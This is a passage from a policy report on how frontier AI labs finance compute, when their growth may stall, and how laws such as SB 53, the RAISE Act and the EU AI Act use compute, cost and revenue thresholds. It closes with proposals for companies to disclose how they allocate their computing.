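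Several of these sources could also fail together. Google rents computing to Anthropic, owns shares in it and guarantees the rent on some of its data centres. It can also make a further $30 billion of funding conditional on revenue targets. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, it would most need outside money just when its suppliers had the strongest reasons to withhold it.

### Will lenders keep lending?

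Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt funding for a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when the company's yearly revenue was below $9 billion.

The larger part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for this one deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It also covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last.

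The remaining $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent them and sublease the space to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack defaults.

This is good evidence that a young company can borrow vast sums against future payments, but weaker evidence that lenders trust Anthropic itself, since Broadcom backs 87% of the TPU debt. Broadcom and its financial partners describe the deal as the first in a programme of more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. Epoch estimates that computing hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt, so the hardware for 20 gigawatts would cost about $600 billion. If Broadcom backed the same share of that, it would be answerable for some $500 billion of debt, so later lenders will probably have to accept more of the risk.

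The cloud companies' capital expenditure is growing about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI, and already takes up most of the operating profits of the firms leading the expansion. If spending keeps growing at that rate, it will soon exceed the cash their businesses bring in unless earnings speed up sharply, and they too will have to borrow more or slow down.

### When the leading laboratories run out of room

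OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry because they started with a small part of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4 times a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Their share of the total therefore rises by a third each year:

> Share after *n* years = starting share × (4 ÷ world growth)ⁿ

Epoch estimates the two companies' combined share at 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, their share would pass 80% within five years and reach 100% after 5.6 years. But the world total may not triple each year. If spending grows 70% and chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, purchases of computing power grow by a factor of only 1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 a year.

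| Starting group | World total grows 3 times a year | World total grows 2.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 20% | 100% by mid-2031 | 100% by late 2028 |
| All five developers, 38% | 100% by spring 2029 | 100% by summer 2027 |

The second row assumes that Google, Meta and xAI also grow 4 times a year, which nobody has established. No group will reach 100%, because other users will outbid the laboratories for some chips, so growth has to slow before these dates. There are early signs that supply is tightening. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 implies its power capacity growing about 2.5 times a year instead of 3.

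After that, the laboratories could keep increasing their computing power fourfold a year only if the whole industry did the same. With chips improving by 30% a year, total spending would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year. Epoch suggests that AI capital expenditure might reach $1 trillion in 2027. It would then have to reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion or more in 2029, which is close to a tenth of today's world economy.

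Only a transformed economy could pay for that, and revenue growth is the main reason to take the possibility seriously. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. They don't expect such growth to continue indefinitely. If the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years.

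A slowdown in spending growth wouldn't halt progress. Even if budgets stayed flat, companies would for some time add more chips each year than they retired, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could keep training new models with the computing power they already had.

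## What do rising costs mean for governance?

Because building frontier AI models costs so much more than following behind, a handful of companies build the most capable models and decide what precautions to take. Cottier and colleagues described this concentration as a trade-off. A few developers could agree on safety measures more easily than many could, but a powerful technology would then develop with little public oversight and little input from universities or the wider society.

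### Is it better to have few developers?

The argument for concentrating frontier AI development in a few companies is that five companies can reach an agreement that fifty could not, and that the chips they would have to limit are physical and countable. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) argues that governments can use compute to see what developers are doing, steer resources towards beneficial uses and enforce bans on reckless development. All of this would be much harder if frontier models were cheap to train.

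In September 2026 Amodei called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). But in November an outside assessment found that Anthropic, Amodei's own company, was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The proposal was only weeks old, so it could hardly have changed that figure.

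An agreement among the leaders in AI would also not cover those behind them, and limits on chips would not stop people from finding better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute needed to develop each. The analysis suggests that caps on compute alone would do little to slow such work.

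The argument against concentration is that the leading developers control the evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote the November assessment with unusually deep access from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) openly states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it will apply for as long as the leading developers compete.

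Companies that can coordinate on safety can also coordinate against regulation. According to the Taiwanese news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied for a year against New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, then announced their support a month after the governor signed it.

One reply is that the law can force companies to disclose more, however few of them there are. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. California, New York and Illinois have enacted transparency laws, but these only partly solve the problem METR describes. California's SB 53, for example, lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe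 and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

### How laws decide whom to cover

A law aimed at the leading developers needs a dividing line. Legislators have tried training compute, training cost and company revenue.

| Law | Compute test | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Training cost over $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Training cost over $100 million | Amended before taking effect |
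| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Enacted |

SB 1047's cost test, set out in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), multiplies a model's training compute by average cloud market prices at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as an attempt by Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, to get similar results through transparency instead of direct mandates. The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) don't mention training cost.

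New York also dropped its cost tests. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a model to cost more than $100 million and its developer to have spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. The governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that a revenue test would replace the developer spending test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The current text, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), also drops the cost test for models and matches SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds.

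The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes it as the point at which the AI Act treats a model as posing "systemic risks".

### What 10²⁶ operations cost

None of these laws gives an exchange rate between operations and dollars. A rough one follows from figures for Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. This is a back-of-envelope calculation that assumes the chips reach 40% of that speed and rent for $2 an hour:

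> 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours
>
> 69 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $140 million

A training run at the American compute threshold would cost somewhat more than $100 million, and one at the European threshold about $14 million. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies a lower price, about $100 million per 10²⁶ FLOP.

If compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.38 each year, the price of 10²⁶ FLOP falls from about $140 million to $101 million after one year, $73 million after two and $28 million after five. A fixed compute threshold would therefore cover cheaper models each year, while a fixed dollar threshold would exempt models trained with more and more compute. For example, $100 million buys about 0.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP today and would buy 3.6 × 10²⁶ in five years.

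SB 1047 covered only models that met both the compute and cost tests, so within about a year the cost test would have started to exempt some models above the compute threshold. The bill let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, but it adjusted the $100 million only for inflation, which would have exempted still more models. Prices can also rise, and after GPU rents went up 30% in early 2026, the same 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $180 million.

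### Why a fixed line covers more models each year

In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many notable models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year, then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum as it had been in the past. The first model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025.

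| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Models over 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. A threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be about a fifth of the largest run's size after one year and a twentieth after two, and many more models would exceed it. The number of notable models also grows, by 18% a year. Epoch counted each new training run once, treating DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built from it, DeepSeek-R1, as a single model. A regulator that counted every released version would have more models to supervise.

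Progress since then looks slower than the median scenario. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in July 2026, a year after its release. On 4 December 2026, IT之家 reported, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those models are not "frontier models" under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, even though some of them advanced the frontier. Anthropic still legally counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, one larger model, but SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models above the threshold. The threshold may therefore exclude some of the strongest models now and still cover many ordinary ones by 2030.

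This is less of a problem if crossing the threshold only leads to further scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends it as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would mean notifying a regulator and testing the model, and the results would help decide which safeguards it needs. Regulators would also update the threshold and combine it with other measures. SB 53 provides for updates by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

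### What a cost threshold misses

A model's measured cost can leave out much of the spending needed to develop it. The first RAISE Act counted only the final training run. If final runs account for 10 to 23% of spending on research computing, as Denain and Wu estimated, a company whose final runs cost just under $100 million could spend between $430 million and $1 billion on research computing in total.

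A cost threshold also misses cheaper models that follow the frontier. At the speed assumed above, DeepSeek-V3's 2.79 million chip-hours come to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below even the European threshold. The first version of the RAISE Act tried to address this by covering any model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its output, if the training cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek-V3's reported cost of $5.6 million was just over that limit, but the clause would have applied only if the company had distilled a covered model, which is hard for an outsider to prove. The amended Act drops the clause. SB 53 doesn't cover such models either, though its opening findings acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

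Models also gain abilities after their main training run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length, yields a different amount of capability for the same compute than earlier stages do, and probably more at present. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act partly address this by counting later training toward a model's total compute. They still don't count the compute a model uses when it runs, though a reasoning model can do better by thinking for longer.

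Cost figures are also easy to dispute. If the developer of the $140 million run reached 50% of the chips' peak speed instead of 40%, the run would need only 56 million chip-hours. If the developer could also defend a rental price of $1.75 an hour, the cost would fall to $97 million and the law would no longer cover the model, even though its training compute would be the same. Outsiders would struggle to contradict this figure, because their estimates for a single model can be off by a factor of three or four.

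Revenue is easier to check, and a company knows last year's figure before it starts training. But revenue measures commercial success. MiniMax and Z.ai, with revenues in the tens of millions of dollars, would be far below the $500 million threshold whatever models they trained, as would a heavily funded start-up with nothing to sell.

### Public computing for researchers

Governments can give universities some of the computing they can't afford. New York's Empire AI, a public-private partnership, has a budget of $500 million, according to 張. Grok 4's final training run cost about the same, and Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 averages about that much every five days.

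The comparison is a little unfair, because Empire AI would keep its hardware after any one run. At the $40,000 per H100 assumed for DeepSeek's cluster, its whole budget would buy 12,500 H100s, or roughly 1% of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. That cluster could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in nearly eight months, but only if no other researchers used it during that time.

California's plan is less advanced. SB 53 creates a group to design a public cluster called CalCompute, but only if legislators provide the money, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

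These sums are too small to make universities competitors at the frontier, and universities will struggle even to keep up with the research. Barnett found that the compute needed for the more demanding algorithmic innovations doubles each year. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.38 a year, a laboratory's budget for such work would have to grow about 45% annually.

Public computing may do more for oversight. New York is setting up a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million of backing, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). 張 reports that the centre will bring together more than 80 researchers, use Empire AI's computers to evaluate advanced systems and help the state review developers' safety plans. Testing a model takes far less computing than training one, but it requires the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

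### Disclosing how companies use their compute

Anthropic proposed in September 2026 that frontier developers publish how they divide their computing, along with measures of how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Wheatley quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Anthropic published a one-week snapshot of its own research computing and said it planned to have several outside organisations check such figures from inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

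Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out how regular disclosure could operate:

1. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, chip type, owner and purpose.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit and separates work that makes models more capable from everything else, including safety research, serving customers and idle time.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
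4. An outside auditor verifies the result.

In one invented example, work on capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute in normal times and 20% during a slowdown. If companies reported figures like these, outsiders could check whether one that had promised to slow down was moving its chips to other work. They could also compare the reported totals with financial accounts and with outside estimates such as Epoch AI's, though only roughly. The top of Epoch's range for Anthropic is about twice the bottom, so outsiders might notice if a company hid half its chips, but not if it hid a tenth.

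Dean and Larsen don't think their basic scheme could verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to cheat. A company might run experiments on computers that the report doesn't cover, or label capabilities research as safety work, even without intending to deceive. Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, which is small enough to detect a fall from 66% to 20%. But if that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the 4% that other research receives in their example, so a report could not show whether a company had doubled its safety work.

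Legal penalties would make false reports riskier. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the figures in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires and later in companies' financial disclosures. A proposed second version of New York's law would add audits by state-licensed firms and possibly limits on companies' computing resources, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

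Even an accurate breakdown would not directly measure what the models can do. A company that halved its capabilities research but found methods twice as efficient would report a slowdown while advancing as fast as before. The published shares also wouldn't show what a particular model cost, unless the company reported each final training run separately.
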